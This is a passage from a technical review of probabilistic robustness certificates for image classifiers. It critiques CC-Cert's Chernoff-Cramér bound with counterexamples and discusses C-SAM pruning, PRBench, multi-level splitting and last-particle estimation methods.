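The grid accuracy is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a network can fail between two grid points. The PCA allows rare failures, but very few at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$. With angles from −10 to +10 degrees, the network may fail on a certified image over at most 0.002 degrees in total, while neighbouring points on an evenly spaced grid lie about one degree apart. A network that fails at a grid angle will usually fail over more than 0.002 degrees around it, so the image should miss the certificate too.

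### What training on transformed images changed

For rotated digits, the PCA at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ was 16.4% (82 of 500 images) with plain training and 97.6% (488 of 500) when the training data included rotated digits. The standard errors are 1.7 and 0.7 percentage points, so the choice of test images cannot explain the difference.

CC-Cert also rejects images that keep their label when rotated if the class probabilities move too much, so the plainly trained network's 16.4% does not necessarily mean that it mislabels the other 418 digits. Training on rotated digits can help by correcting wrong labels and by making the probabilities steadier.

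The method certified almost no images under compositions, which apply several transformations to the same image. Combined transformations shift the class probabilities further than single ones, and the Chernoff bound becomes useless once the average discrepancy reaches the margin. A PCA near zero can therefore occur whether the network fails often or on only a few percent of the combinations.

### Two rows where the certificate beats the grid

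PCA is higher than grid accuracy in two rows of the results, at 10.4% against 10.2% and 13.4% against 13.0%. Each image accounts for 0.2 percentage points, so these figures correspond to 52 images against 51 and 67 against 65.

If both scores cover the same 500 images, at least one of the 52 certified images has a known failing parameter value, because only 51 images passed the grid. By the same count, the second row has at least two such images. The standard error of about 1.5 points does not affect this conclusion, which concerns only these particular images.

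The certificates could still be correct, because a certified image may have a few parameter values that fail, and the grid may have landed on one. For a single continuous parameter, this would be a coincidence. If the failing values make up a share of $10^{-4}$ and lie at random, a grid of 20 points hits one with probability 0.002. The chance of at least one hit over 52 certified images is then at most about 10%, and the chance of two or more over 67 is below 1%.

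If the transformation has two parameters and the grid covers 20 values of each, there are 400 grid points. Each image then has up to a 4% chance of a hit, and one would expect as many as two hits among 52 images. A parameter with only a few possible values, such as a whole-number blur size, changes the calculation in the other direction, because each value has a sizeable probability and a single failing value is enough to make the certificate false.

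A mismatch between the grid and the sampled range would also produce such rows. An engineer with the network could find the cause by locating the failing value for the image and sampling densely around it. Without that check, one or two images out of 500 do not show that CC-Cert is unreliable or that it finds robustness the grid search missed.

### The comparison with Clopper-Pearson

Pautov and colleagues also compared their bound with the Clopper-Pearson bound. They attribute their method's advantage to its use of the distribution of $Z$, whereas Clopper-Pearson uses only a count.

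With 6,000 samples, no failures and an error level of $(1/2)^{30}$, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.35%, so it cannot certify any image at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$. Certification at that threshold would take about 208,000 samples per image.

To certify at $10^{-4}$, CC-Cert also needs a clean run, in which no sampled discrepancy reaches the margin. If one of the 200 discrepancies in a batch reaches the margin, its exponential is at least 1 at every temperature, so the batch average is at least 1/200, or 0.5%. After a clean run, CC-Cert can go below 0.35% only because it makes assumptions about the distribution of $Z$.

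### C-SAM: the certificate as a yardstick for pruned networks

Few people have used CC-Cert since. Pautov (2025) still teaches the method with the original theorem in the lecture slides *Доказательства в машинном обучении* ("Proofs in Machine Learning"), and also uses it to show how narrow proofs in machine learning tend to be, since it deals with one fixed network and one known type of change.

The main recent application is by He and Chen, who use the PCA to score compressed networks. Phones and cameras have little memory, so engineers prune networks by deleting many of their weights. Pruning can make a network more sensitive to changes in its input even when its accuracy barely changes. Their method, C-SAM (Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization), tries to take this sensitivity into account when choosing which weights to delete.

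C-SAM starts from a trained network and gives each weight, or each larger block of weights, a mask value between 0 and 1. It then adds random noise to the mask values and adjusts them so that networks with slightly different masks give similar class probabilities. The penalty on $Z/d$ pushes the masks towards networks that also tolerate changes to the image. A third term keeps the graded masks close to the final mask, which either keeps or deletes each weight. C-SAM then trains the remaining weights for another 50 rounds.

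The test covers three kinds of change. An image generator adds a smile to photographs of faces, where the task is to recognise the person. Another generator adds a warm sunrise behind the flower in flower photographs. The third change adds artificial fog to CIFAR-10 images. Each change has a strength between 0 and 1, where 1 is the full change.

He and Chen certify 100 test images per setting at $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$, with 10 batches of 100 samples. The table gives the PCA for ResNet-18, a common image network, and for pruned versions with half the weights deleted. All the networks were trained on the larger of two sets of transformed images.

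| Network | Smile | Sunrise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 71% | 81% | 86% |
| Unpruned, adversarial training | 14% | 26% | 1% |
| Smallest weights deleted | 66% | 55% | 56% |
| HYDRA | 48% | 64% | 64% |
| S²-SAM | 55% | 76% | 21% |
| C-SAM | 74% | 91% | 82% |

HYDRA uses an adversarial training objective to choose which weights to delete. S²-SAM first deletes small weights, then retrains the network so that small changes to the remaining weights have little effect on its errors.

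C-SAM scores highest among the pruned networks in all three columns. It lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly on flowers and CIFAR-10, and by about five points on faces, from 83.8% to 79.1%. He and Chen write that it beats every baseline on PCA, but the unpruned network does better under fog. With 70% of the weights deleted, C-SAM also falls behind the unpruned network on smiles, 63% to 71%, and further behind on fog, 67% to 86%.

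With 100 test images, a PCA between 20% and 80% has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. The difference between two networks' PCAs has a standard error of roughly 6 points if the networks were tested on separate samples of images. Sampling error could therefore easily explain the lead of 74% over 71% on smiles, but not the lead of 82% over 56% on fog. If both networks were tested on the same 100 images, the comparison could be more precise, depending on how many images count toward only one network's PCA.

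The same problem affects the tests of C-SAM's components. Removing one component at a time lowered the PCA on smiles from 74% to between 66% and 71%, which is weak evidence that each one matters. The chosen settings for the starting masks, the noise and the penalty threshold also had the highest PCA in the three comparisons He and Chen report. Choosing a setting because it had the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate its PCA, unless the final score comes from fresh images.

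He and Chen's largest reported gain is 42 points, for a different network, GoogLeNet, on smiles. Its PCA was 49% with C-SAM and 7% when the smallest weights were deleted instead. The gap is far too large to be noise, but part of it comes from C-SAM's higher accuracy on the original faces, which was 71% against 44%.

### What the PCA measures in these tests

At He and Chen's settings, the PCA is, apart from near-ties, the share of correctly labelled images for which none of the 1,000 sampled discrepancies reached the margin. A single discrepancy at or above the margin makes its batch average at least 1/100, ten times the tolerance, which rules out a certificate. If all 1,000 stay at least 0.001 below the margin, the highest temperature on the grid makes every exponential smaller than $e^{-10}$, and the image passes. Having all 1,000 samples stay below the margin would be unsurprising even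 at a failure probability of exactly 0.1%, where it happens 37% of the time.

The strongest transformation in the sample largely determines the outcome. The largest of 1,000 strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 0.999 on average. If a network's probabilities change steadily as the fog thickens, checking the image once at full fog gives nearly the same answer as the whole certificate.

This helps to explain why transformed training data had such an effect. He and Chen trained on full-strength smiles and sunrises, the images that are hardest to pass. For the unpruned network under fog, the PCA rose from 26% without foggy training images to 80% with 10,000 of them and 86% with 20,000. But when the number of sunrise images went from 1,000 to 4,000, the PCA of the network pruned of its smallest weights fell from 71% to 55%, although its accuracy dropped by only about one point.

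The rule also allows another explanation for the poor results of adversarial training, which trains a network on pixel changes chosen to fool it. He and Chen conclude that resistance to pixel changes does not carry over to natural changes, and they may be right. But the adversarially trained network still labels 75% of the original CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a PCA of 1% does not show that it mislabels them in fog. Networks trained this way tend to give less extreme probabilities, which makes their margins smaller, so a modest discrepancy is enough to block the certificate. Counting the wrong labels among the 1,000 samples already drawn would show which explanation holds.

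### Adversarial training looks better under pixel noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods on 229 networks, using random pixel noise rather than transformations such as fog or smiles. They cite CC-Cert but do not use it. One of their measures, ProbAcc, is the share of images whose estimated failure probability is within a tolerance. It resembles the PCA but does not provide a certificate.

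On this measure, adversarial training usually beats methods designed for random noise. The benchmark results are tentative evidence that there may be little practical need for training methods specifically for probabilistic robustness.

ProbAcc excludes images that the network mislabels before any noise is added, while the PCA includes them in the denominator as failures. Multiplying ProbAcc by the accuracy on the original images gives the PCA. The table shows the converted values for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel and a tolerance of 1%.

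| Training | Accuracy without noise | ProbAcc | Share of all test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training drops from first place to last because it loses 11 points of ordinary accuracy and gains 8 points of ProbAcc. Each round also takes ten times as long as a round of training with random noise. Adversarial training leads again when the noise is four times stronger. Averaged over all test images, the network then labels both the original and a noisy copy correctly about 80% of the time after adversarial training, 66% after training with random noise and 45% after ordinary training.

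## Does the Chernoff-Cramér certificate hold?

Pautov and colleagues certify images at tolerances down to $10^{-10}$ after testing 6,000 transformed copies of each. A sample this small cannot rule out rare failures by itself, so the certificates depend on the paper's stated assumption that the coefficient of variation $C_v$ of $e^{tZ}$ is about 1. The calculations below apply the published algorithm and theorem to simple cases. They are new derivations except where a source is cited.

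### What a clean sample supports

A sample is clean if none of its discrepancies reaches the margin $d$. A single discrepancy at or above the margin makes its batch average at least 1/200, as noted earlier, and dividing by the slack factor raises this lower bound to about 0.56%. A certificate at $10^{-4}$ therefore requires a clean sample.

The certificate requires very little beyond a clean batch. For such a batch, the algorithm selects the highest available temperature, $10^4$. If the largest sampled discrepancy is $g$ below the margin, then $U$ is at most $e^{-10{,}000g}/0.9$, which is below $10^{-4}$ once $g$ exceeds 0.0010 and below $10^{-10}$ once $g$ exceeds 0.0024. Tightening the tolerance from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-10}$ therefore excludes only images with a sampled discrepancy within 0.0024 of the margin.

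Each certificate implies a clean sample, so anyone who doubts the assumption can still use the published results at the weaker Clopper-Pearson tolerance, which is 0.35% at the stated confidence of $1 - 2^{-30}$. For the network trained on rotated digits, the certified accuracy of 97.6% at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ becomes at least 97.6% at 0.35%. He and Chen's certificates rest on 1,000 clean samples each, which support a tolerance of 0.69% at 99.9% confidence instead of the stated 0.1%.

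### A network with a narrow window of failures

Suppose a network chooses between two labels and gives a photograph scores of 0.80 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", so that $d = 0.3$. It returns the same scores at every angle between −10 and +10 degrees, except in a window 0.002 degrees wide, where it swaps them. The discrepancy $Z$ is 0.6 with probability $10^{-4}$ and 0 otherwise. The label is wrong at every angle in the window, so the failure probability $p$ is exactly $10^{-4}$.

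All 6,000 sampled angles miss the window with probability $0.9999^{6000} \approx 55\%$. When they do, each batch average is $e^{-0.3t}$. At a temperature of $10^4$ this is $e^{-3000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. The method then certifies the photograph at $10^{-10}$, although its failure probability is a million times larger. The stated confidence allows such an error in about one run in a billion, but here it happens in more than half of runs.

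Theorem 1 itself survives, because the photograph violates its condition on $C_v$. The true Chernoff bound at temperature $t$ is

$$m(t) = 0.9999\,e^{-0.3t} + 0.0001\,e^{0.3t},$$

and its smallest value is 2.0%, at $t \approx 15.4$. At this temperature $e^{tZ}$ equals 1 for almost every rotation and about 10,000 for the rare ones. Its mean is about 2 and its standard deviation about 100, so $C_v$ is about 50. With the published settings, the theorem limits the chance of an underestimate to

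$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + 200 \times 0.1^2/50^2}\right)^{30} \approx 97.6\%.$$

The actual chance at this temperature is 55%, so the theorem is correct but gives almost no protection. The table shows the same calculation for other window sizes, always with $d = 0.3$ and $Z = 0.6$ inside the window.

| Failure probability | Chance of a clean sample | Best Chernoff bound | $C_v$ at that temperature | Theorem 1's limit on the error level |
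|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $6 \times 10^{-27}$ | 19.9% | 4.9 | 9.3% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.25% | 6.3% | 16 | 79% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 55% | 2.0% | 50 | 97.6% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 99.4% | 0.2% | 500 | 99.98% |

When the failure probability is $10^{-2}$, the sample is practically certain to contain failures, so false certificates are not a concern. At $10^{-3}$, one run in 400 produces a false certificate, a rate over two million times the stated error level.

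The network is contrived, but it shows that the procedure has no valid error level that covers every network. It does not show that any published certificate is false. Experiments would have to establish whether real networks have failure windows this narrow. Such windows may explain why certified accuracy exceeded grid accuracy in two rows of the results, but a mismatch between the grid and the sampled range could also explain it.

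### A condition that the sample cannot check

An engineer might try to verify the condition by computing $C_v$ from the sampled discrepancies. In a clean run of the example, every $Z$ is 0 and every exponential equals 1, so the sample $C_v$ is 0. If the harmless discrepancies were instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, the sample value at $t = 15$ would be about 0.22. Either result would reassure the engineer, but the true value is about 50.

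Even a batch that contains a large discrepancy can understate the problem, because the coefficient of variation of 200 positive numbers cannot exceed $\sqrt{199} \approx 14$, however extreme one of them is. Comparing the batches doesn't help either, because in a clean run all 30 lack the same rare value and therefore agree perfectly.

The difficulty is that the condition is itself a claim about rare events. Let $X = e^{t(Z-d)}$, with mean $m$, and consider any set $A$ of rotations with probability $q$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the contribution of these rotations to the mean is at most

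$$\mathbb{E}[X \mathbf{1}_A] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[X^2]\,q} = m\sqrt{(1 + C_v^2)\,q},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 for rotations in $A$ and 0 for all others. If $C_v \le 1$, a set of rotations needs a probability of at least one eighth to supply half the mean. In the counterexample, one rotation in 10,000 supplies half of it. To assume that $C_v$ is about 1 is therefore to assume that no rare group of rotations matters much, which is close to what the certificate is supposed to establish.

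The same inequality shows how much work the assumption does. Let $A$ be the rotations with $Z \ge d$, so that $X$ is at least 1 on $A$ and $q \le \mathbb{E}[X\mathbf{1}_A]$. Combining this with the inequality above gives

$$\Pr[Z \ge d] \le (1 + C_v^2)\,m^2.$$

If $C_v \le 1$, a Chernoff bound of 1% implies a failure probability of at most 0.02%, so someone who accepts this assumption could claim a stronger guarantee than CC-Cert does.

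Without any knowledge of the network, the most one can say about $C_v$ follows from the range of $Z$. Since $Z$ lies between 0 and 1, $e^{tZ}$ lies between 1 and $M = e^t$. A quantity in this range with mean $\mu$ has a variance of at most $(\mu - 1)(M - \mu)$. Dividing by $\mu^2$ and taking the worst possible $\mu$ gives

$$C_v \le \frac{M-1}{2\sqrt M} = \sinh(t/2).$$

The error level of $(1/2)^{30}$ requires $C_v \le \sqrt2$, which this formula guarantees only for temperatures up to 2.29. The margin is never more than 0.5, so at those temperatures every exponential is at least $e^{-1.15} \approx 0.32$, and $U$ cannot fall below 35%. This version of the certificate is valid for every network, but such a high $U$ makes it useless for nearly all of them.

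To their credit, Pautov and colleagues state their assumption, and a conditional guarantee is a respectable result. But Pautov's 2025 lecture slides omit the condition and present the conclusion as true "with high probability". The lecture has a section on whether the assumptions of proofs hold in practice, but its example is a different theorem, about adversarial attacks that transfer from one network to another. There Pautov distinguishes assumptions that an experiment can check from those that restrict the class of functions. No experiment of this size can check the condition on $C_v$ when failures are rare, even though it looks like the first kind of assumption.

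### Choosing the temperature after seeing the sample

Theorem 1 also requires a temperature fixed in advance, whereas the algorithm picks one for each batch after drawing the samples. In the counterexample, if the certifier had fixed $t = 15.4$ in advance, a clean run would give $0.0098/0.9 \approx 1.1\%$. This underestimates the true Chernoff bound of 2.0%, but it is still more than a hundred times the failure probability, so the certificate would be true. The published algorithm instead picks $t = 10^4$, where the true bound is about $10^{1299}$, and reports practically zero.

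Fixing the temperature does not remove the danger by itself, though. At $t = 40$, a clean run gives $7 \times 10^{-6}$, which is below the failure probability of $10^{-4}$. A certifier who wants a tolerance of $10^{-10}$ must use a high temperature, because $U$ can never be less than $e^{-td}$, so even with the largest possible margin of 0.5, $t$ must be at least 46.

Setting some batches aside to choose the temperature and using the rest for the estimate does not help either, although it is a valid way to separate the two steps. If the first batches are clean, they lead to choosing the highest available temperature, and if the remaining batches are also clean, the estimate is still near zero.

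The union bound over the grid of temperatures requires an upper bound on $C_v$ at every temperature, and an upper bound of 1 is rarely realistic at high temperatures. As $t$ grows, $C_v$ tends to $\sqrt{1/q_{\max} - 1}$, where $q_{\max}$ is the probability that $Z$ takes its largest value. This limit is at most 1 only if the largest discrepancy occurs in at least half of all rotations.

Quite harmless networks violate the condition too. Suppose that $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 0.25 and $d = 0.3$, so that the label never changes. Then

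$$1 + C_v^2 = \frac{0.25\,t}{2}\coth\frac{0.25\,t}{2},$$

and $C_v$ passes $\sqrt2$ at a temperature of about 24, where the Chernoff bound is still 5%. A bound near $10^{-10}$ needs a temperature of about 372. There $C_v$ is 6.7, and Theorem 1 limits the error level only to 28%. The certificate at $10^{-10}$ happens to be true in this case, but the theorem does not justify it at the stated confidence.

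The printed grid has 500 temperatures up to $10^4$, about 20 apart. This is far too coarse at the low end for rare failures. In the counterexample, the temperature near 20 gives a true Chernoff bound of 4.3%, compared with 2.0% at the best temperature, and every bound from 40 upwards exceeds 100%. A coarse grid weakens certificates but doesn't invalidate them, since each temperature gives a correct bound if the expectation is known.

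High temperatures can also cause overflow. Standard double-precision arithmetic can represent exponentials only up to about $e^{709}$. With $d = 0.3$ and $t = 10^4$, $e^{td}$ is $e^{3000}$, which becomes infinity if computed separately. Dividing a finite number by infinity gives zero, and dividing infinity by infinity gives an undefined value, which some minimization routines ignore and others return. Computing $e^{t(Z-d)}$ in one step avoids the undefined values. The code behind the published figures may not use the printed grid, so anyone reproducing them should check both the grid and how the code handles overflow.

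### When averages of exponentials converge

Physicists face the same estimation problem when they infer free energies or the probabilities of rare fluctuations from experiments. Rohwer and colleagues ask up to what temperature $t$ a sample of a given size gives a reliable average. At each $t$, the expectation of $e^{tX}$ depends mainly on values of $X$ near one point, which moves towards larger, rarer values as $t$ rises. The average is reliable as long as the sample is likely to contain values near that point. At higher temperatures, the largest value in the sample dominates, and the logarithm of the average becomes linear in $t$, whether or not the true function is.

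For a Gaussian variable, the threshold grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the sample size, so going from a thousand samples to a million raises it by a factor of 1.4. The results are more favourable for bounded variables such as the discrepancy $Z$, which cannot exceed 1. The threshold grows with the square root of the sample size if the variable's density falls to zero linearly at the upper end, and with the cube root if it falls quadratically. In the quadratic case, doubling the temperature takes eight times as many samples.

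Rohwer and colleagues find no threshold for a variable with only two values. In their test, the variable is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and 20 samples are enough for accurate estimates at every temperature. This is consistent with the counterexample, where $Z$ also has only two values, because the estimate has the right behaviour at high temperatures "as soon as the sample contains one 0 and one 1". In their test, 20 draws lack one of the two values with a probability of about 4 in 100,000. In the counterexample, 6,000 draws lack the larger value with a probability of 55%, and the estimate is then wrong at every temperature that matters.

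Rohwer and colleagues also count uniform variables among the favourable cases, because the logarithm of the true expectation is nearly a straight line at high temperatures and the sample estimate soon has roughly the right slope. But a certificate uses the expectation itself, so a small error in the slope causes an error that grows exponentially with the temperature. For the harmless network with $Z$ uniform between 0 and 0.25, about half of all batches give an estimate more than 400 times too low at $t = 10^4$.

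Their analysis also explains why $C_v$ is harder to estimate than the Chernoff bound. The variance of $e^{tX}$ depends on the expectation at twice the temperature:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(e^{tX}\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{2tX}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tX}\big]^2.$$

Rohwer and colleagues therefore trust ordinary error bars only up to half the threshold. In the counterexample at $t = 15.4$, rotations in the window supply half of $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$ but 99.99% of $\mathbb{E}[e^{2tZ}]$. Between half the threshold and the full threshold, they recommend splitting the sample into smaller samples and measuring how much the estimates vary. CC-Cert's batches would allow this check, but the check can detect a problem only if at least one batch contains the rare value.

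*Estimating large deviation rate functions* proves a result that sounds more encouraging. The chance of misjudging the moment generating function decays exponentially with the sample size, even for unbounded variables and for the whole function at once. The rate of decay is the relative entropy between the distribution that the sample appears to come from and the true one. In the counterexample, a clean sample appears to come from a network with $Z = 0$ at every angle. The relative entropy is then

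$$-\ln(1 - 10^{-4}) \approx 10^{-4},$$

and the chance of being misled after 6,000 samples is $e^{-0.6} \approx 55\%$, the same as before. Exponential decay at such a low rate takes a long time to become useful. Bringing this chance down to $2^{-30}$ takes about 208,000 samples, exactly as many as a plain count of failures needs at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$.

### What a smooth network changes

Small rotations usually change a picture only slightly, and most networks' class probabilities change gradually in response. If one can prove a limit on how fast those probabilities change, even a modest sample can justify a very strong claim.

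Suppose that $Z$ changes by at most 0.1 per degree, and that all 6,000 sampled discrepancies lie at least 0.05 below the margin. If $Z$ reached $d$ at some angle, it would be above $d - 0.05$ at every allowed angle less than half a degree away. None of the samples can lie in that neighbourhood. It is at least half a degree wide, even if the failing angle is at the end of the range, so the samples all miss it with probability at most

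$$\left(1 - \frac{0.5}{20}\right)^{6000} \approx 10^{-66}.$$

The sample therefore rules out any failure almost surely. This is stronger than a certificate at $10^{-10}$, because it covers every angle from −10 to +10 degrees.

More generally, if $Z$ changes by at most $L$ per degree (a Lipschitz constant), the true maximum of $Z$ exceeds the largest of 6,000 sampled values by more than $0.069L$ with probability at most $2^{-30}$. With a gap of 0.05 below the margin, the argument still works for a network that changes by up to 0.72 per degree. The counterexample is far steeper, since its class probabilities move by 0.6 at the edge of a window 0.002 degrees wide.

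Once a Lipschitz constant is available, however, testing a fixed grid of angles is better than random sampling. In the example with 0.1 per degree, the engineer can test the 21 whole-degree angles from −10 to +10. Every other angle in the range is within half a degree of one of these, so if $Z$ is more than 0.05 below the margin at all 21, the label cannot change anywhere in the range. This proof needs 21 runs of the network instead of 6,000 and has no error level. The grid of 20 values that Pautov and colleagues used for their empirical robust accuracy would do nearly as well. If its angles are evenly spaced across the range, they are 1.05 degrees apart, and it is enough for $Z$ to be 0.053 below the margin at each one.

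Both approaches require many evaluations when several transformations are applied at once. Suppose there are four parameters, each with a range of 20 units, and that $Z$ changes by at most 0.1 when no parameter changes by more than one unit. A grid then needs $20^4 = 160{,}000$ points. With random sampling, at least one sample must land in a neighbourhood that may lie in a corner of the parameter space, where each sample has a probability of only $0.025^4$ of landing in it. At an error level of $2^{-30}$, random sampling therefore needs about 53 million samples.

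The Lipschitz constant has to come from a proof about the network and the transformation. Estimating it from neighbouring samples would repeat the mistake made with $C_v$, because the steepest slopes may lie in windows that no sample reached. For an arbitrary deep network, a provable constant can be so large that the argument is useless.

One way around this is to change the classifier. *General Lipschitz* (Oseledets, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2024), a method that Pautov helped to develop, certifies classifiers that have been smoothed by averaging their predictions over random transformations. Averaging limits how fast the output can change with the transformation parameters. The method covers changes such as blurring, shifts and gamma correction (a common brightness adjustment), and combinations of them. It requires that applying such a change twice is equivalent to applying it once with a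 different parameter. Rotating a digital photograph does not quite meet this requirement, because interpolating between pixels twice blurs the picture more than doing it once. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

### Which repairs are valid

Lowering the slack factor from 0.9 to 0.5 does not help, because it only nearly doubles $U$, which makes no difference when the value is $e^{-3000}$. Dividing the same 6,000 samples into more batches does not help either, because it cannot add the failures that the samples missed.

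The small tolerances cannot be justified even by the more promising approach of keeping the exponentials and replacing Theorem 1 with one of the existing inequalities that hold for every bounded variable. Suppose that $Z$ is 0.6 with probability 0.35% and 0 otherwise, again with $d = 0.3$. The best Chernoff bound for this network is 11.7%, and all 6,000 sampled discrepancies are zero with probability of about $2^{-30}$. If a method reported much less than 11.7% after 6,000 discrepancies of zero, it would underestimate the Chernoff bound for some networks more often than the confidence allows. Directly counting how often $Z$ reached the margin gives 0.35% for the same data. Without an assumption about the network, the exponentials therefore make the certificate weaker than the direct count does.

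The table compares the valid options for a photograph with $d = 0.3$ and 6,000 sampled discrepancies of zero, at a confidence of $1 - 2^{-30}$. The last row is for testing the midpoints of 6,000 equal intervals instead of random angles.

| Method | What it assumes about the network | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson count | nothing | at most 0.35% of rotations fail |
| Chernoff bound with a valid estimate | nothing | no tolerance below 11.7% |
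| Theorem 1 at a temperature fixed in advance | a proven limit on $C_v$ at that temperature | a tolerance of at least $e^{-0.3t}/0.9$ |
| Random angles with a Lipschitz constant | $Z$ changes by less than 4.3 per degree | no rotation fails |
| Grid with a Lipschitz constant | $Z$ changes by less than 180 per degree | no rotation fails |

The third row keeps the structure of CC-Cert, and its error level follows from the proven limit on $C_v$. That limit can be derived from a model of the disturbance that implies a distribution for $Z$. A certifier who assumes the limit instead can still publish the result, as long as they state the assumption and the temperature next to the tolerance in the certificate. For the photograph with the narrow window, the certificate would read "at most one rotation in ten billion fails, if $C_v$ is at most $\sqrt2$ at a temperature of 80". $C_v$ at that temperature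 is about 100, so the condition is false and the statement is vacuously true.

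## How can failure probabilities too small for plain sampling be bounded?

Counting failures among random transformations takes about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon$ runs of the network for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and confidence $1-\alpha$, or 69 billion runs at a tolerance of $10^{-10}$ and 99.9% confidence. A certifier can try to avoid this many runs by steering the samples towards transformations that nearly change the label, or by calculating the failure probability from the network's weights.

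### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues replace one rare event with a chain of common ones. Let $L$ again be the lead of the correct label over its strongest rival, so that the classifier fails when $L \le 0$. Choose levels $\ell_1 > \ell_2 > \dots > \ell_K = 0$. A copy of the photograph can only fail if its lead has dropped below every level, so

$$p = \Pr[L \le \ell_1]\cdot\Pr[L \le \ell_2 \mid L \le \ell_1]\cdots\Pr[L \le 0 \mid L \le \ell_{K-1}].$$

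The algorithm picks the levels as it goes. With the settings that Webb and colleagues recommend, it works as follows for random pixel noise.

1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies and compute their leads.
2. Keep the 1,000 copies with the smallest leads. The largest lead among them is the new level.
3. Duplicate survivors at random until there are 10,000 copies again.
4. Change the noise in each copy 1,000 times by small random steps, undoing any step that lifts the lead above the level or leaves the allowed range. This makes the duplicates differ from one another.
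5. Repeat from step 2 until at least 1,000 copies fail, then record the share that fails.

Suppose that six rounds each keep 10% of the copies and that 4,000 of the 10,000 copies fail in the seventh. The estimate is then

$$\hat p = 0.1^6 \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{-7}.$$

If the copies in each round were independent, this estimate would have a standard error of about 7%. Plain sampling needs about 450 million runs for the same precision, while splitting uses about 70 million, nearly all of them in step 4. The advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer. At $p = 10^{-10}$, splitting takes about 100 million runs, while plain sampling takes about a trillion.

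Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties, a formal verifier had shown that 172 could be violated. Splitting found a violation of every one, typically in about 3 seconds. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about 3 minutes and found no violation for 8 of the 172 properties. On a network with 2 million parameters for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, an estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

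If no failure exists, the levels may keep moving towards zero forever. The algorithm therefore stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen floor, which was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, in one experiment. That zero has no error level. The only theoretical guarantee is that the estimate is correct on average, provided that the leads have a continuous distribution and step 4 produces perfect samples.

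A certificate needs an upper bound on the failure probability $p$, but knowing that a non-negative estimate $\hat p$ has mean $p$ gives only a lower bound. By Markov's inequality, $\hat p$ exceeds $1{,}000p$ with probability at most 0.1%, so $p \ge \hat p/1{,}000$ with 99.9% confidence. There is no similar upper bound because $\hat p$ can have the right mean and still be far too low in almost every run.

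### Removing one sample at a time

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) changes the procedure to obtain an error level. Its "last particle" method keeps $N$ copies, sometimes only two. At each step, it replaces the copy that has the largest lead with a random copy whose lead is smaller.

For a random copy, let $u$ be the probability that another copy has a smaller lead. If the leads have a continuous distribution, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so $-\ln u$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The copy with the largest lead has the smallest of $N$ such values, which is exponential with mean $1/N$. Because exponential distributions are memoryless, each later removal adds another independent exponential amount with the same mean. The number of removals before the leads reach zero therefore follows a Poisson distribution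 with mean $N\ln(1/p)$.

The method certifies the photograph if $m$ removals pass without reaching a failure. To keep the chance of a false certificate below $\alpha$, it uses the smallest $m$ for which

$$\Pr\big[\text{Poisson}\big(N\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big) \ge m\big] \le \alpha.$$

With two copies, $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the mean is 46 and $m$ is 69. If each replacement takes 40 random steps, the test needs about 2,760 runs of the network, compared with 69 billion for plain sampling.

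The formula is exact for any number of copies, but it assumes every replacement is a fresh, independent draw from the copies with smaller leads. In practice, the method duplicates a remaining copy and moves it in random steps. Tit and colleagues prove that if the steps can reach every part of the input space, the error level approaches the stated one exponentially fast as the number of steps per replacement grows. They do not give an error level for 40 steps.

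Tit and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Checking each network against five safety properties gave 225 cases. At a tolerance of $10^{-50}$, the method certified all 107 cases that a worst-case verifier had proved safe, but also 9 that the verifier had shown to be unsafe. They attribute these 9 errors to a tolerance that was still too high. But the networks have only five inputs, and a box that fills $10^{-50}$ of a five-dimensional range has sides of about $10^{-10}$ of the range, which is finer than single-precision arithmetic can usually resolve. It seems more likely that the random steps missed larger regions of failure. All ten repetitions gave the same verdicts, so repeating the test did not reveal the problem.

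On ImageNet photographs with pixel noise of up to 0.02, a test of the ResNet50 network at a tolerance of $10^{-15}$ took 34 seconds and 1,537 runs on average. It certified 81 of 100 images.

### Following the gradient

Random steps rarely lower the lead when an image has thousands of pixels. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to reduce the lead fastest. Hard levels give no slope to follow, so they use a smooth substitute:

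$$q(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(1, e^{-tL})\big].$$

$q(t)$ equals 1 at $t = 0$ and falls to $p$ as the temperature $t$ grows. Every value in between is an upper bound on $p$, tighter than the Chernoff bound $\mathbb{E}[e^{-tL}]$ at the same $t$ because it caps the contribution of each failure at 1. The method estimates the ratios $q(t_1)/q(0)$, $q(t_2)/q(t_1)$ and so on, then multiplies them. After each increase in temperature, it discards some copies with large leads, duplicates others, and uses the gradient to move them all.

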